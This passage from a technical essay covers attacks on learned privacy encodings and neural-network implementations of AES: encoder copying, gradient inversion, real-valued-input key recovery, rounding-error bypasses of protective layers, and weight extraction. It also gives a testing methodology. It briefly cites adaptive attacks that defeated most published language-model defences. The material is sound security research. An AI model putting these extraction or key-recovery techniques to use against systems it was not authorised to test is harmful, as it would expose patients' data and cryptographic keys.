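This takes few pairs. One encoding contains 256 × 2,048 = 524,288 numbers, and each number gives one equation that the weights must satisfy. Carlini and colleagues put the number of weights at roughly 30 million, and 30 million divided by 524,288 is about 57, so around 60 pairs supply enough equations. (The designers give 22.9 million weights, which would lower the figure to 44.) Having enough equations doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the solution. The individual weights also aren't unique, since swapping two units inside a layer leaves the function unchanged, but the attacker needs only a copy that gives the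 same outputs.

Training still works when many of the pairs are wrong, so the attacker can fit the copy of the encoder before the matching is perfect, encode every X-ray with it, and match the results against the published encodings. This also gave a perfect score, although the earlier steps had already solved the challenge.

Gradient descent here adjusted the weights of a copy of the encoder, as in ordinary training. With an accurate copy, an attacker can use gradient descent on the input to invert the encoding of an unknown X-ray. Each patch of 256 pixels produces 2,048 numbers, so the attacker has plenty of values to match. Carlini and colleagues made the copy but didn't report using it to reconstruct any X-rays. However, Yala and colleagues had themselves assumed that anyone who obtained the encoder could easily recover the images.

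### The designers' reply

In a statement printed in the attack paper, Yala and colleagues replied that this was the easier of their two challenges. In the harder one, which nobody had solved at the time, the attacker has the encodings and other public X-rays but not the originals. They agreed that the current version was insecure in the easier setting and blamed the ReLU, but argued that someone who already has all the originals has no reason to attack.

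That argument is weak. A hospital that uses NeuraCrypt publishes a diagnosis with each encoding, so anyone who has a patient's X-ray and can find its encoding learns the diagnosis. The designers' own test also gave the attacker the originals. A secure cipher must also resist known-plaintext attacks, and Carlini and colleagues point out that a patient can get a known plaintext by having a scan and asking to see it.

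They also object that a scheme can pass the harder challenge without hiding anything. The challenge scores attackers on how well they predict the encodings of new images. Suppose an encoder publishes the image followed by a long string of random-looking bits computed from it by a secret function. No attacker can predict the bits, so they all score badly even though the image is in plain view. The designers replied that recovering the original data would also count as solving their challenge. If so, the counterexample reveals a fault in the scoring rule but is little evidence about NeuraCrypt itself.

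The two sides also disagreed about whether neural encoders can work in principle. The designers said that calling the approach fundamentally broken would require a proof of impossibility. Carlini and colleagues offered a theorem about the ideal encoder. Given one healthy X-ray and one diseased one, an ideal encoder could use different keys to turn them into endless random images with the right diagnoses, enough to train an accurate classifier from two examples. Building the encoder is therefore at least as hard as solving the diagnostic problem that the data was supposed to help with. This rules out the ideal encoder as a practical goal, but not neural encoders with weaker guarantees. Those are still subject to the earlier distinguishing attacks, which extend to encoders with a secret key if the attacker can have other images encoded.

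Carlini and colleagues concede that their attack needs some of the original data as well as the encodings. But a hospital can't withdraw a dataset that people have already downloaded, so an attack found ten years later would still expose the same patients.

### Newer encodings

Xiao and Devadas's 2021 scheme, DAUnTLeSS, passes images through fully connected networks and also mixes them. Yala and colleagues report that its designers found that an attacker with known pairs of original and encoded images can easily reverse the encoding for simple data such as handwritten digits, but that complex images and mixing make this harder.

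Research on such encodings continues. Hirose, Imaizumi and Kiya published a learnable image encryption method for vision transformers in 2025. *Beyond Classification* (2026) examines which tasks networks can still learn from images transformed for privacy, and *Secure-by-Disguise* (2026) evaluates methods of disguising medical images. If any of these methods withstood its designers' own attacks, that would be weak evidence of security, because InstaHide and NeuraCrypt both withstood their designers' attacks before outsiders broke them.

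*Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (2026) belongs to a line of work that tries to prove limits on how accurately any attacker could reconstruct an input. The impossibility theorems don't rule out such a limit, because they leave open whether an encoding can prevent reconstruction. If its assumptions about the data hold, the limit would cover every attack, as the guarantee of differential privacy does. But an attacker who has a patient's X-ray could still find the matching record, even if the encoding has a proven limit.

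## Standard ciphers in differentiable form

Differentiability does not by itself make a cipher weak. An attacker can easily rewrite any standard cipher as a differentiable function. The cipher is a long sequence of simple operations on bits, and each operation has a formula that gives the right answer for 0 and 1 but also accepts values in between, such as 0.3. The attacker can then compute the slope of the output with respect to every key bit. For a well-designed cipher these slopes are almost useless, and the attacks that do work on ciphers in this form don't use them.

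### AES built from ReLU units

AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, encrypts much of the world's internet traffic. AES-128 XORs 128 bits of plaintext with a 128-bit key and then runs ten rounds. A round replaces each byte using a fixed table called the S-box, mixes the bytes, and XORs the result with a round key derived from the main key.

Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Neural Cryptography*, wrote AES as a network of ReLU units. In a talk with the same title, co-author Adi Shamir showed how to build it from corner functions. A corner function is 1 for one particular string of bits and 0 for every other string of the same length. For three bits and the string 101, it is

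ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)

At (1, 0, 1) this gives 1. At (1, 1, 1) it gives ReLU(0) = 0, and the other six strings also give 0.

Each output bit of the S-box is 1 for 128 of the 256 possible input bytes, so it is the sum of 128 corner functions. The eight output bits together take 1,024 units. XOR takes two units, because ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x) = |x − k|. The rest of AES needs only more XORs and small tables. For inputs of 0 and 1, the finished network gives exactly the same ciphertexts as AES.

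Gradient descent gets almost no information from this network. For inputs between 0 and 1, a corner function equals 1 minus the sum of the distances between each input and the matching bit of its string, or 0 if that is negative. If all eight inputs of an S-box are 0.5, the distances to any string add up to 4, so every corner function is 0 and stays 0 after a small change. At least one of the 256 functions is positive in at most 256/8!, or about 0.6%, of the space of possible inputs. If the attacker feeds an S-box random numbers between 0 and 1, the S-box will almost always return eight zeros with a slope of exactly zero.

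### Soft parity

The attacker can choose smoother formulas to avoid these flat regions. With 1 for the bit 0 and −1 for the bit 1, as in the one-time pad example, the XOR of n bits, also called their parity, is the product

P = x₁x₂…xₙ

and the derivative with respect to xᵢ is the product of all the other inputs. A soft bit is a value between −1 and 1, where 0 means undecided. With 32 soft bits of size 0.5, each derivative has size 0.5³¹, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the target parity is 1, the derivative of the squared loss is about twice that. With a step size of 1, moving an input by 0.001 would take about a million steps. The 16-bit number format float16, which is common in machine learning, would round the derivative to zero.

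A larger step size or Adam can compensate for small derivatives, but the gradient also gives no useful direction. Suppose the current guess consists of 32 bits, each exactly 1 or −1, and has the wrong parity. The derivative of (P − 1)² with respect to xᵢ is 4xᵢ, so gradient descent with small steps moves every bit towards zero. The bits move at the same rate because flipping any one of them would correct the parity. As they shrink together, the loss falls from 4 to just above 1 and the gradient vanishes, leaving every bit undecided between 1 and −1.

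Soft bits also give wrong results when a calculation uses them more than once. For actual bits, x ⊕ y ⊕ x = y, because the two copies of x cancel. For soft bits, x·y·x = x²y, so if x is 0.5, y shrinks to a quarter of its size. A cipher uses each bit many times over several rounds, so the intermediate values quickly shrink towards zero.

### When a nearly correct key is no better than a random one

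Cryptographers design ciphers to have the avalanche property, which means changing any one bit of the plaintext or key changes about half of the ciphertext bits, in no obvious pattern. Parity is an extreme case of this sensitivity, since flipping any input bit always flips the output.

Gradient descent works only if better guesses produce better matches. Suppose the attacker knows a plaintext and its AES-128 ciphertext and wants the key. A key with 127 correct bits gives a ciphertext with about 64 wrong bits, and so does a random key. The loss is therefore about the same for almost all keys and drops to zero only at the right one. Soft bits extend the loss to points between keys, but they add no information about which key is right.

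One way to estimate the slope is to treat each soft key bit as a coin toss and define the soft output as the average output over all the keys the tosses could produce. If every key bit is undecided, the derivative with respect to one of them is half the difference between the average output over keys where that bit is 0 and the average over keys where it is 1. Each average covers 2¹²⁷ keys. If the outputs look random, the positive and negative ones nearly cancel, and the derivative is typically about 2⁻⁶⁴, or 5 × 10⁻²⁰. The attacker couldn't compute these averages without trying every key. Replacing the operations one at a time gives an approximation that takes little computation, but repeated bits create an additional problem.

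This estimate applies to an ideal cipher. AES seems to behave like one in this respect, but nobody has proved that every relaxation of AES lacks a useful slope.

### Why gradient training fails on parities

The same cancellation makes parities hard to learn. Suppose each example is a random string of n bits, labelled with the parity χ(x) of a secret subset of them. A network f trained with squared error has, for each weight w, the gradient

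2 · average of (f(x) − χ(x)) ∂f/∂w

The secret subset affects the gradient only through the average of χ(x) ∂f/∂w. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. Because of this, squaring the average for each of the 2ⁿ possible subsets and adding the results gives the average of (∂f/∂w)². For a typical subset, the secret therefore changes the gradient by only about 2^(−n/2) times the usual size of ∂f/∂w. With 32 bits that is one part in 65,536, and estimating an average that precisely takes roughly 2³², or four billion, random examples.

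A function can resist gradient training and still offer no security. Parities, for instance, are easy to learn with Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations. Each example gives one equation about which bits are in the subset, and slightly more than n examples are enough to find the subset.

Shamir reports that researchers have repeatedly tried and failed to train networks on pairs of AES plaintexts and ciphertexts. The networks memorised the training pairs but couldn't encrypt new plaintexts. *Dreaming of Keys* cites a 2012 result that seems to contradict this for DES, the standard before AES. After training on about 2,000 pairs, a network got an average of 8.3% of the bits wrong on unseen pairs. Linear cryptanalysis, the classic known-plaintext attack on DES, needs about 2⁴³ pairs. Such a large improvement would need independent replication before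 anyone relies on it.

### Do learned ciphers keep usable gradients?

These failures suggest a reason to distrust learned ciphers. Gradient training can find a function only if the loss has a usable slope along the way, and there is almost no slope for functions that behave like large parities. In a learned cipher, small changes to the input are therefore likely to cause only small changes to the output, which would help an attacker who runs gradient descent on the message or the key. Abadi and Andersen's cipher fits this description, since each key bit strongly affected only a few of the ciphertext numbers.

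A nonzero gradient for the weights during training doesn't guarantee a nonzero gradient for the input afterwards, so the argument has a gap. In the notation of the first section, the gradient for the first layer's weights is e₁xᵀ and the gradient for the input is A₁ᵀe₁. Suppose one input x feeds two units, each with a weight of 1, and the errors at the two units are 1 and −1. The weight gradients are x and −x, so training can continue. The input gradient is 1 − 1 = 0, so gradient descent can't change the input.

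The attacker also has only the finished network, while training used the slopes of all the unfinished networks before it. Gradient training can produce a function with zero slope at every valid input, as it did with CryptoNet, the small network from the section on learned ciphers. Each of CryptoNet's ciphertext values depends on the cosine of an angle, and once the designers had rounded the weights, that angle was a multiple of π for every valid message and key. The slope of the cosine is zero at those points, so a search that starts from any definite guess of the bits never moves, even if the guess is wrong. The attacker can avoid this by starting between 0 and 1, so it isn't a real defence.

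A designer can also add a conventional cipher or hash function to a trained network, and the argument then doesn't apply to the combination. The argument is a good reason to suspect a learned cipher and test it with gradient descent, but it doesn't prove that the cipher is weak.

### What gradients can reveal to an attacker who designs the questions

Its first step, that training can't find hard functions, holds for the networks and loss functions people normally use, but it isn't a theorem either. In *Is ML-Based Cryptanalysis Inherently Limited?* (CRYPTO 2024), Shafran, Malach and colleagues asked whether gradient-based attacks are weaker in principle than other attacks. An ordinary attacker can examine each plaintext–ciphertext pair directly. In their setting, a gradient-based attacker chooses a model and a loss function and sees only the gradient for the model's parameters, averaged over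 all the pairs.

They proved that the second attacker can do anything the first can, because it can recover the pairs from the averages by choosing its questions well. For example, suppose the hidden inputs are 0110, 0011 and 1101. The attacker uses a model that outputs its only parameter, θ, if the input starts with a chosen prefix and 0 otherwise, along with a loss whose slope is 1. The averaged gradient is then the fraction of inputs that start with that prefix. The prefix 0 gives 2/3, 00 gives 1/3 and 000 gives 0, so exactly one input starts with 001. The prefix 0010 also gives 0, so that input must be 0011.

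Shafran and colleagues' first method searches prefixes in a similar way, and the number of questions it needs grows in proportion to the number of pairs times the length of each input. Another of their methods uses only ordinary gradient descent. The attacker chooses the model, the loss, the starting parameters, the step size and the number of steps, then reads the pairs from the final parameters.

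This shows that averaging need not destroy the information that gradient-based attacks need, which removes one reason for dismissing them. It doesn't show that gradient descent can break a cipher. After extracting the pairs, the simulated attacker runs the ordinary attack on them, so if that attack takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the simulation takes at least as many. The gradients are also for a model that the attacker designed, and the cipher need not be differentiable.

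The result is consistent with the calculation about parities, which assumed an ordinary network and gradients with some error. With exact gradients and specially designed queries, the attacker can extract the examples and apply Gaussian elimination to them. Shafran and colleagues don't establish how far their result holds with noisy gradients or a standard loss such as squared error. They also cite earlier work showing that training at low precision is no more powerful than a weaker learner that sees only approximate averages.

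Ordinary training has helped with some conventional attacks. In 2019 Gohr trained a network to recognise pairs of Speck32/64 ciphertexts whose plaintexts differed in a chosen way. Speck32/64 is a small cipher with 22 rounds, and the network beat the classical methods on versions cut down to between five and eight rounds. It also led to an attack on 11 rounds, half the full number, which needed more data but only an estimated 2³⁸ steps instead of 2⁴⁶.

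### Phantom gradients

In *Dreaming of Keys* (2021), Åvald Sommervoll applied gradient descent directly to the unknown bits of a relaxed cipher. He called the slopes phantom gradients because the original functions have no gradients. He replaced XOR with x + y − 2xy, the soft parity formula for bits written as 0 and 1. Its derivative with respect to x is 1 − 2y, which is zero when y is 1/2.

The method sometimes failed even with two unknown bits. In one test, the attacker saw x₂ and x₁ ⊕ x₂, so XORing the two gives x₁. Gradient descent found the correct answer, (0, 0), from 9,599 of 10,000 random starting points. Starting from (1, 1), it cycled and never reached that answer.

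Sommervoll then tried the building blocks of Ascon, a cipher for small devices. Ascon repeatedly applies three operations to a state of 320 bits:

- It XORs part of the state with a known constant. Gradient descent undid this in one step.
- It passes groups of five bits through an S-box. Gradient descent recovered the input when three of the five bits were already known, which left only four possibilities.
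- It XORs every bit with two others from the same 64-bit word. Gradient descent never recovered a full word, even when Sommervoll added a rule that pushed values away from 1/2.

The third operation is easy to reverse because it consists only of XORs. It gives 64 linear equations in 64 unknown bits, which Gaussian elimination solves almost instantly. Ascon gets its security from combining such operations with S-boxes over many rounds, which the experiments didn't reach. Sommervoll blamed the zero slope at 1/2 for the failure. *The Phantom Gradient Attack* (Sommervoll, 2021) studies other replacements for XOR.

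### Fuzzy bits and hash functions

Goncharov (2019) applied a similar relaxation to cryptographic hash functions in *Using fuzzy bits and neural networks to partially invert few rounds*. A hash function turns a message into a short, fixed-length string, and finding any message that gives a particular hash should be infeasible. Goncharov used the same formula for XOR and replaced AND with ab, NOT with 1 − a, and addition with a soft version that carries fractions from one bit to the next.

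He then trained a network to take a hash and output a soft message. The loss compared the soft hash of that message with the hash the network had received, so backpropagation ran through the hash function into the network's weights. Training the network on a single hash, which is closer to an ordinary input search than to learning an inverse, gave similar results on average. For the final test, he rounded the messages to actual bits and counted the wrong bits in their hashes.

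| Hash function | Rounds used | Message length | Wrong hash bits, trained network | Wrong hash bits, random messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-1 | 1 of 80 | 32 bits | 2.9 | 16.1 |
| SHA-1 | 2 of 80 | 64 bits | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| SHA-1 | 5 of 80 | 160 bits | 64.8 | 80.0 |
| MD5 | 4 of 64 | 128 bits | 53.1 | 63.9 |
| SHA-2 (256 bits) | 4 of 64 | 128 bits | 110.0 | 128.1 |
| SHA-3 (256 bits) | 1 of 24 | 64 bits | 0 | 120.1 |

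The networks did better than chance, but the advantage shrank quickly with more rounds. For SHA-1 messages longer than 160 bits, it disappeared at seven or eight rounds. With one round of SHA-3, lengthening the message from 64 to 96 bits raised the number of wrong bits from 0 to about 44.

As expected, the soft bit values collapsed toward 0.5. Goncharov took an ordinary message, changed one bit from 0 to 0.000000000001 and left the others at exactly 0 or 1. After 20 rounds of SHA-1, the output bit he was tracking was 0.5, equally far from 0 and 1.

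Addition was the main obstacle for SHA-1. When Goncharov replaced every addition in the two-round version with XOR, the network made no errors on 1,024 test hashes. With addition, it had gotten 13 bits wrong per hash. After only two rounds, each output bit of the XOR version depends on only a few message bits, so the soft parities are still small. Addition is harder because a carry can pass through many positions. Even when the network only had to find two 32-bit numbers with a given sum, it got about half a bit wrong on average.

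Five rounds of SHA-1 on a 160-bit message are easy to undo exactly, because an attacker can read the result of every round from the output and recover the message words one at a time by subtraction. The trained network still got 65 of the 160 hash bits wrong. SAT solvers, programs that search for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, had already inverted 28 rounds of MD5 by 2012.

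Goncharov doesn't claim to have an attack, and says his method is much weaker than such solvers even for small numbers of rounds. His networks and Sommervoll's experiments were small. An improved relaxation might do better, but it would still have to deal with the avalanche property over the full number of rounds.

### Asking the network to encrypt numbers that aren't bits

Gerault and colleagues used a different attack to break their ReLU version of AES. Their attacker can't see the key, which is stored among the network's hidden weights. But while an ordinary AES chip accepts only 0 and 1, the network accepts any real numbers as plaintext "bits", so the attacker can submit values such as 0.3 or −7 and read the real numbers that come out.

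(With the weights, no search would be necessary. Campbell, in *Parameter-Resident Cryptographic Material as an Unscoped Surface for Post-Quantum Migration*, built a 30-layer ReLU network that computes AES-128 exactly, with the main key in its parameters. Anyone who can read those parameters can extract the key.)

Shamir uses a single corner function to show how much real-valued inputs help an attacker. Suppose the attacker has black-box access to a corner function of n bits and wants to find the string that makes it positive. With only 0s and 1s, nearly every query returns 0, and the attacker may have to try almost all 2ⁿ strings. With real numbers, n queries are enough. The attacker sets every input to 0.5 and, in each query, adds n to a different one. The output is positive if that bit of the string is 1, and zero if it is 0.

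For the string 101, the queries are (3.5, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 3.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 3.5). The function ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) returns 2.5, 0 and 2.5, so the recovered bits are 1, 0 and 1. For 128 bits, the attacker needs 128 queries instead of up to about 2¹²⁸.

The attack on AES finds the key bits used in the first XOR, |x − k|. The attacker submits a plaintext in which one bit x is slightly above 0, and then the same plaintext with that bit slightly below 0:

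| Key bit | Result for x = 0.01 | Result for x = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

If the key bit is 0, the rest of the network receives the same values both times and returns the same ciphertext. If it is 1, the two ciphertexts usually differ. In a sample run of the code published with *Deep Neural Cryptography*, the attack recovered all 128 key bits from 512 pairs of queries. For AES-128, the key in the first XOR is the main key, so the attacker can then decrypt anything encrypted with that key.

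One repair is to clip every input to the range from 0 to 1, so the attacker can't use values below 0. Shamir describes another attack for this case, which uses the S-box. The attack is easiest to follow if each corner function is narrow enough to be zero all around the other strings, as ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 3) is. The S-box's corner functions are then all zero near 01010010, the only byte for which it outputs 00000000, so a small change to the input there has no effect. Near any other byte, at least one output bit is 1, and a small change to the input changes that bit slightly, which usually changes the ciphertext too.

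The attacker therefore tries all 256 values of a plaintext byte until small changes to it stop affecting the ciphertext. If this happens at 11001010, the key byte is

11001010 ⊕ 01010010 = 10011000

This takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 tests for 16 bytes, matching the number of query pairs in the published sample run for the clipped network. Gerault and colleagues report that their attack on full AES-128 always succeeded.

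In each of these attacks, the attacker compares outputs for a few chosen inputs and works out the first-round key from whether the output changes, without computing any gradients. The later rounds, which make gradient descent fail, make this easier because they spread a tiny change in the first round across the whole ciphertext. The attacks work with ReLU, which isn't smooth at zero, and Shamir describes a similar attack on networks that use a smooth S-shaped function.

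The attacks exploit how the network extends AES to numbers that AES was not designed to handle. A service could stop the attacks by rejecting such numbers in ordinary software before they reach the network. This may not be possible if the network has to do everything itself, for instance on a chip that runs only neural networks.

The first XOR in AES-256 uses only half of the key. In *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, Kim and Lee (2026) recovered the second round key, which supplies the other half, in about 2³⁹ queries. They say that earlier attacks on the unprotected network had reached only the first round key. Five months earlier, though, Kwangjo Kim (2026) had reported in *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations* recovering the main key for all three key lengths, using a number of queries proportional to 128 times the number of rounds. The two claims conflict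 unless Kwangjo Kim's attacker has more access to the network, so the higher figure, 2³⁹, is the safer estimate for an attacker who sees only the final output.

### Layers that hide the key

Gerault and colleagues also found a way to protect the network. They start by pushing each input towards 0 or 1:

STEP(x) = 3(ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3))

This is 0 for inputs up to 1/3, rises from 0 to 1 between 1/3 and 2/3, and is 1 for inputs from 2/3 upwards. Shamir points out in a later version of his talk that a continuous network must have such an in-between region, because it can't jump from 0 to 1. An attacker could still submit 0.5 and look for signs of the key in the output.

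The network therefore blanks its output whenever an input falls in that region. It does this with a second function:

RECT(x) = 3(ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3) + ReLU(x − 1))

RECT(x) is 0 at x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1/3, stays there until x = 2/3 and returns to 0 at x = 1. The mask is the sum of RECT over all the inputs. Subtracting the mask from every output bit and applying a ReLU forces the whole output to zero if any input is between 1/3 and 2/3. If every input is exactly 0 or 1, the mask is zero and the ciphertext doesn't change.

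Suppose the attacker submits 0.1 for one bit and ordinary bits for the rest. STEP turns the 0.1 into 0, so the network encrypts an ordinary plaintext. The mask is 0.3, so each 1 in the ciphertext becomes 0.7 and each 0 stays 0. The attacker could have computed this output from the ordinary ciphertext without knowing the key. The same reasoning applies to every real-valued input, so these inputs reveal nothing about the key that ordinary plaintexts don't, and the attacker still has to break AES itself.

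In the published benchmark, the protection increased encryption time by only 2.8% for a single block and 0.3% for 10,000 blocks. It also works for a network that checks digital signatures, where the danger is a forgery rather than a leaked key. An attacker might find a list of real numbers that the network accepts as a valid signature, even though no nearby string of bits would pass. With the protective layers, any real-valued forgery can be converted into an ordinary one, so forging a signature is as hard as in the original scheme.

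Shamir suggests that the same layers could protect a network's other weights against the kind of extraction attack described in the first section. But this requires legitimate inputs to be bits. An image classifier has to accept pixel values between 1/3 and 2/3, so the mask would blank its output for almost any photograph.

### Rounding errors bring the leak back

The proof treats the network's values as exact real numbers, but computers round them. In September 2026, Kim and Lee recovered the first round key of the protected AES-128 network with 128 chosen queries. They used an input value that the first protective step fails to turn into 0 or 1. Such a value exists in all four number formats they tested, including the 64-bit one, so higher precision doesn't fix the problem.

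A very large input can cause this kind of failure. Near ten million, the 32-bit format float32 can store only whole numbers. If x is 10,000,000, the computer rounds x − 1/3 to 10,000,000 and x − 2/3 to 9,999,999. Their difference is 1 instead of 1/3, so STEP returns 3 instead of 1. The same rounding makes RECT return 0, so the mask doesn't blank the output. The first XOR then computes |3 − k|, which is 3 if the key bit is 0 and 2 if it is 1, and the rest of the network receives values that the proof had ruled out.

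Kim and Lee's repair clamps every finite input to the range from 0 to 1 before the STEP function. An input of ten million then becomes 1, which STEP handles correctly. The clamp blocks their attack without changing the cipher or the proof for exact numbers. It is still an open question whether the whole network can be proved secure with rounded numbers.

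## How to test whether a learned encoding hides its input

Few learned encodings come with a proof of security, and the protected AES network leaked its key despite having one. An assessor therefore has to attack the encoding to see what can be recovered. One successful attack shows that the encoding leaks, but a failed attack may only mean that the assessor chose the wrong one, so much of the work is finding out why an attack failed.

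### Write down the claim

The claim "the encoding is private" is too vague to test until we specify what the encoding hides, from whom, and what information and tools that person has.

Suppose a phone app turns a photograph of its owner's face into 512 numbers and sends them to a server, which compares them with the numbers it stored at enrolment. The company might claim that the server's operator, who has the app's weights, can't reconstruct a recognisable face. It can't claim that the operator learns nothing, because the server has to determine whether two photographs show the same person. The operator can therefore usually tell the owner's photograph from a stranger's, so the encoding fails the two-message game by design.

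Anyone making the claim also has to state how many inputs share a key, how precisely the attacker sees the output, and how much computing power the attacker has. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue for assuming that the attacker has a lot of computing power. They don't count a defence as computationally secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day.

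### Run the attacks, weakest access first

An encoding that fails against a weak attacker also fails against a stronger one, so the cheapest tests come first.

1. Freeze the encoder and train new eavesdroppers on its outputs. In Abadi and Andersen's experiments, fresh eavesdroppers read more than the one trained alongside the cipher. Vary their design and starting weights, and train some of them to play the two-message game.
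2. Train a learned inverse on inputs of the right kind. If the encoder rounds its output or adds noise, the training pairs should include that.
3. Collect known and chosen plaintexts under one key. Encode the same input twice, then change one value and see how much of the output moves. If the encoder is linear, f(x) = Ax + b, an input of all zeros returns b, and an input with a single 1 returns b plus one column of A. For 100 input values, 101 queries reveal the whole encoder.
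4. Use the weights to run gradient descent on the input, and on the key too if it is unknown. Vary the starting point, the prior and the distance measure.
5. Where the encoder expects bits, submit other numbers, such as 0.5, −0.01 and ten million, in every number format the encoder accepts. Such inputs exposed the keys of the AES networks in the previous section.

Each attack needs two controls. The first is an encoding known to leak its input, such as the same network without its protection. If the attack fails on that encoding, the attack is broken. The second is a one-time pad with fresh keys, where no attack can beat chance. If the attack appears to beat chance, the experiment has a fault, such as a reused key.

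### Score each attack against a guess

The baseline is the best guess of someone who has the attacker's background knowledge but sees no ciphertext. If 30% of the messages are "yes", always guessing "yes" recovers 30% of them exactly, so an attack that recovers 31% is barely better than guessing. For pictures of faces, the assessor can compare each reconstruction with its original and then with a picture of someone else. If the two scores are about equal, the reconstruction probably shows a typical face rather than the person in the original.

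Overall accuracy can hide the leak of a sensitive attribute. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. Someone who calls every patient healthy is right 900 times. An attack that flags 60 of the ill patients and 40 healthy ones as ill is right 920 times, only two percentage points better. But a flagged patient has a 60% chance of being ill, compared with 10% for a patient picked at random. The assessor should report how often the attack is right about the people it flags, as well as its overall accuracy.

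In the two-message game, the baseline is 50% accuracy, and the score is the advantage, which is accuracy minus 1/2. Small advantages take many trials to detect. In n trials, pure guessing gets n/2 right on average, with a standard deviation of (√n)/2. The table shows how surprising 52% accuracy would be from guessing alone.

| Trials | Correct answers | Probability that guessing does at least as well |
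|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 520 | 11% |
| 2,500 | 1,300 | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 5,200 | 0.003% |

With the usual threshold of 5%, a score of 52% first counts as evidence at about 1,700 trials. That is too few to plan for, because an attack whose true success rate is 52% would score below 52% about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting an advantage a, the assessor needs roughly

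n = 1.55/a²

trials, which is about 3,900 for a = 0.02 and 15,500 for a = 0.01. The theorem about useful instance encodings guaranteed the attacker an advantage of only about 0.0003 for a dataset of 1,000 examples. Detecting that would take about 14 million trials, so an ordinary test can miss leaks that cryptographers would not accept.

The calculation assumes independent trials. If every trial uses the same key, the result may not hold for other keys. The assessor should also use one set of trials to choose the best attack and another to score it, because at a 5% threshold, about one useless attack in twenty will appear to work.

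If an attack succeeds in 5,000 of 10,000 trials, its true success rate is probably below 51%. Another attack on the same encoding could still succeed every time.

### Why a failed search proves little

If an encoder rounds its input to one decimal place, an output of 0.7 shows that the input was between 0.65 and 0.75. But the slope of the rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent never leaves its starting point. An assessor who relied on this search would wrongly conclude that the encoder hides its input.

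Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that this mistake was common in related research on defences against adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Attackers find these changes by gradient descent on the input. Nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, were claimed to withstand attackers who had the weights. Seven of them relied on making the gradient hard to use.

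Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences, and to 55% for the other. The remaining two defences trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and its accuracy under attack was still 47% with one and 15% with the other. The attacks were designed to fool classifiers, but inversion follows the same kind of gradient and can fail for the same reasons.

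They give a remedy for each of three faults:

- If a step such as rounding has no useful slope, run it exactly on the forward pass and replace it with a similar smooth function on the backward pass.
- If the network behaves randomly, average the gradient over many runs.
- If the gradient vanishes or explodes in a long computation, rewrite the input as x = h(z), where h produces only inputs that the troublesome step leaves unchanged, and search over z.

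The first remedy breaks the rounding encoder. On the backward pass, the attacker substitutes a function whose output equals its input, so the slope is 1. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.5, a starting input of 0.22 gives an output of 0.2 and an error of −0.5, so the input moves to 0.47. It then moves to 0.57, 0.62 and 0.67, where the output reaches the target of 0.7 and the search stops. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute on both passes worked much less well against some defences, or not at all.

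Restarts help when the search gets stuck in a poor region. If restarts don't help, the assessor can try a method that needs no gradient, such as an evolutionary search or a learned inverse.

Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that a defence has spoiled the gradient. The right-hand column adapts them to inversion.

| Sign in attacks on classifiers | Counterpart in inversion |
|---|---|
| One large step works better than many small ones | One step reaches a lower loss than a long search |
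| Attacks without the weights beat attacks with them | A learned inverse recovers more than gradient descent |
| The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it may change the image | The loss stays above zero, although the original input would make it zero |
| Random sampling succeeds where gradients fail | Random inputs match the output better than the search result does |
| Allowing larger changes doesn't help | Revealing part of the input doesn't help to recover the rest |

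An assessor who has the original inputs can add a sixth check by starting the search very close to one of them. If the search can't reduce the loss even from there, the problem is probably the gradient.

Passing all these checks doesn't prove that the gradient is sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers had started to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although the signs miss some cases. Researchers also still overestimate defences more generally. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences for language models and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

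### Can the designer keep the weights secret?

Secret weights would prevent direct gradient descent on the input, but a query attack that Carlini and colleagues published in 2020 can recover the weights of small networks. The attack assumes a known architecture, full-precision outputs and ReLU activations. The researchers called ReLU the only fundamental assumption and said that an activation function that isn't piecewise linear would prevent the attack. Later work has weakened all three assumptions.

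*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) extended weight extraction to networks that use GELU, sigmoid and other smooth activation functions. These functions are nearly straight outside a narrow region, and the attack compares the network's behaviour in neighbouring straight regions. It can also identify which activation function the network uses. For some functions, the weights were easier to recover than with ReLU.

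Hiding the architecture doesn't help much either. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that guesses the width of each layer and tests the guess by running part of the extraction. If a layer has three units and the attacker guesses five, the weights recovered for the next layer end in two zeros, which reveals the right width. For convolutional networks, *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the pattern of zeros in the recovered weights. Each convolutional unit reads only a small patch of the image, so the nonzero weights show the patch's size and position. This method recovered the architecture of every network it was tested on.

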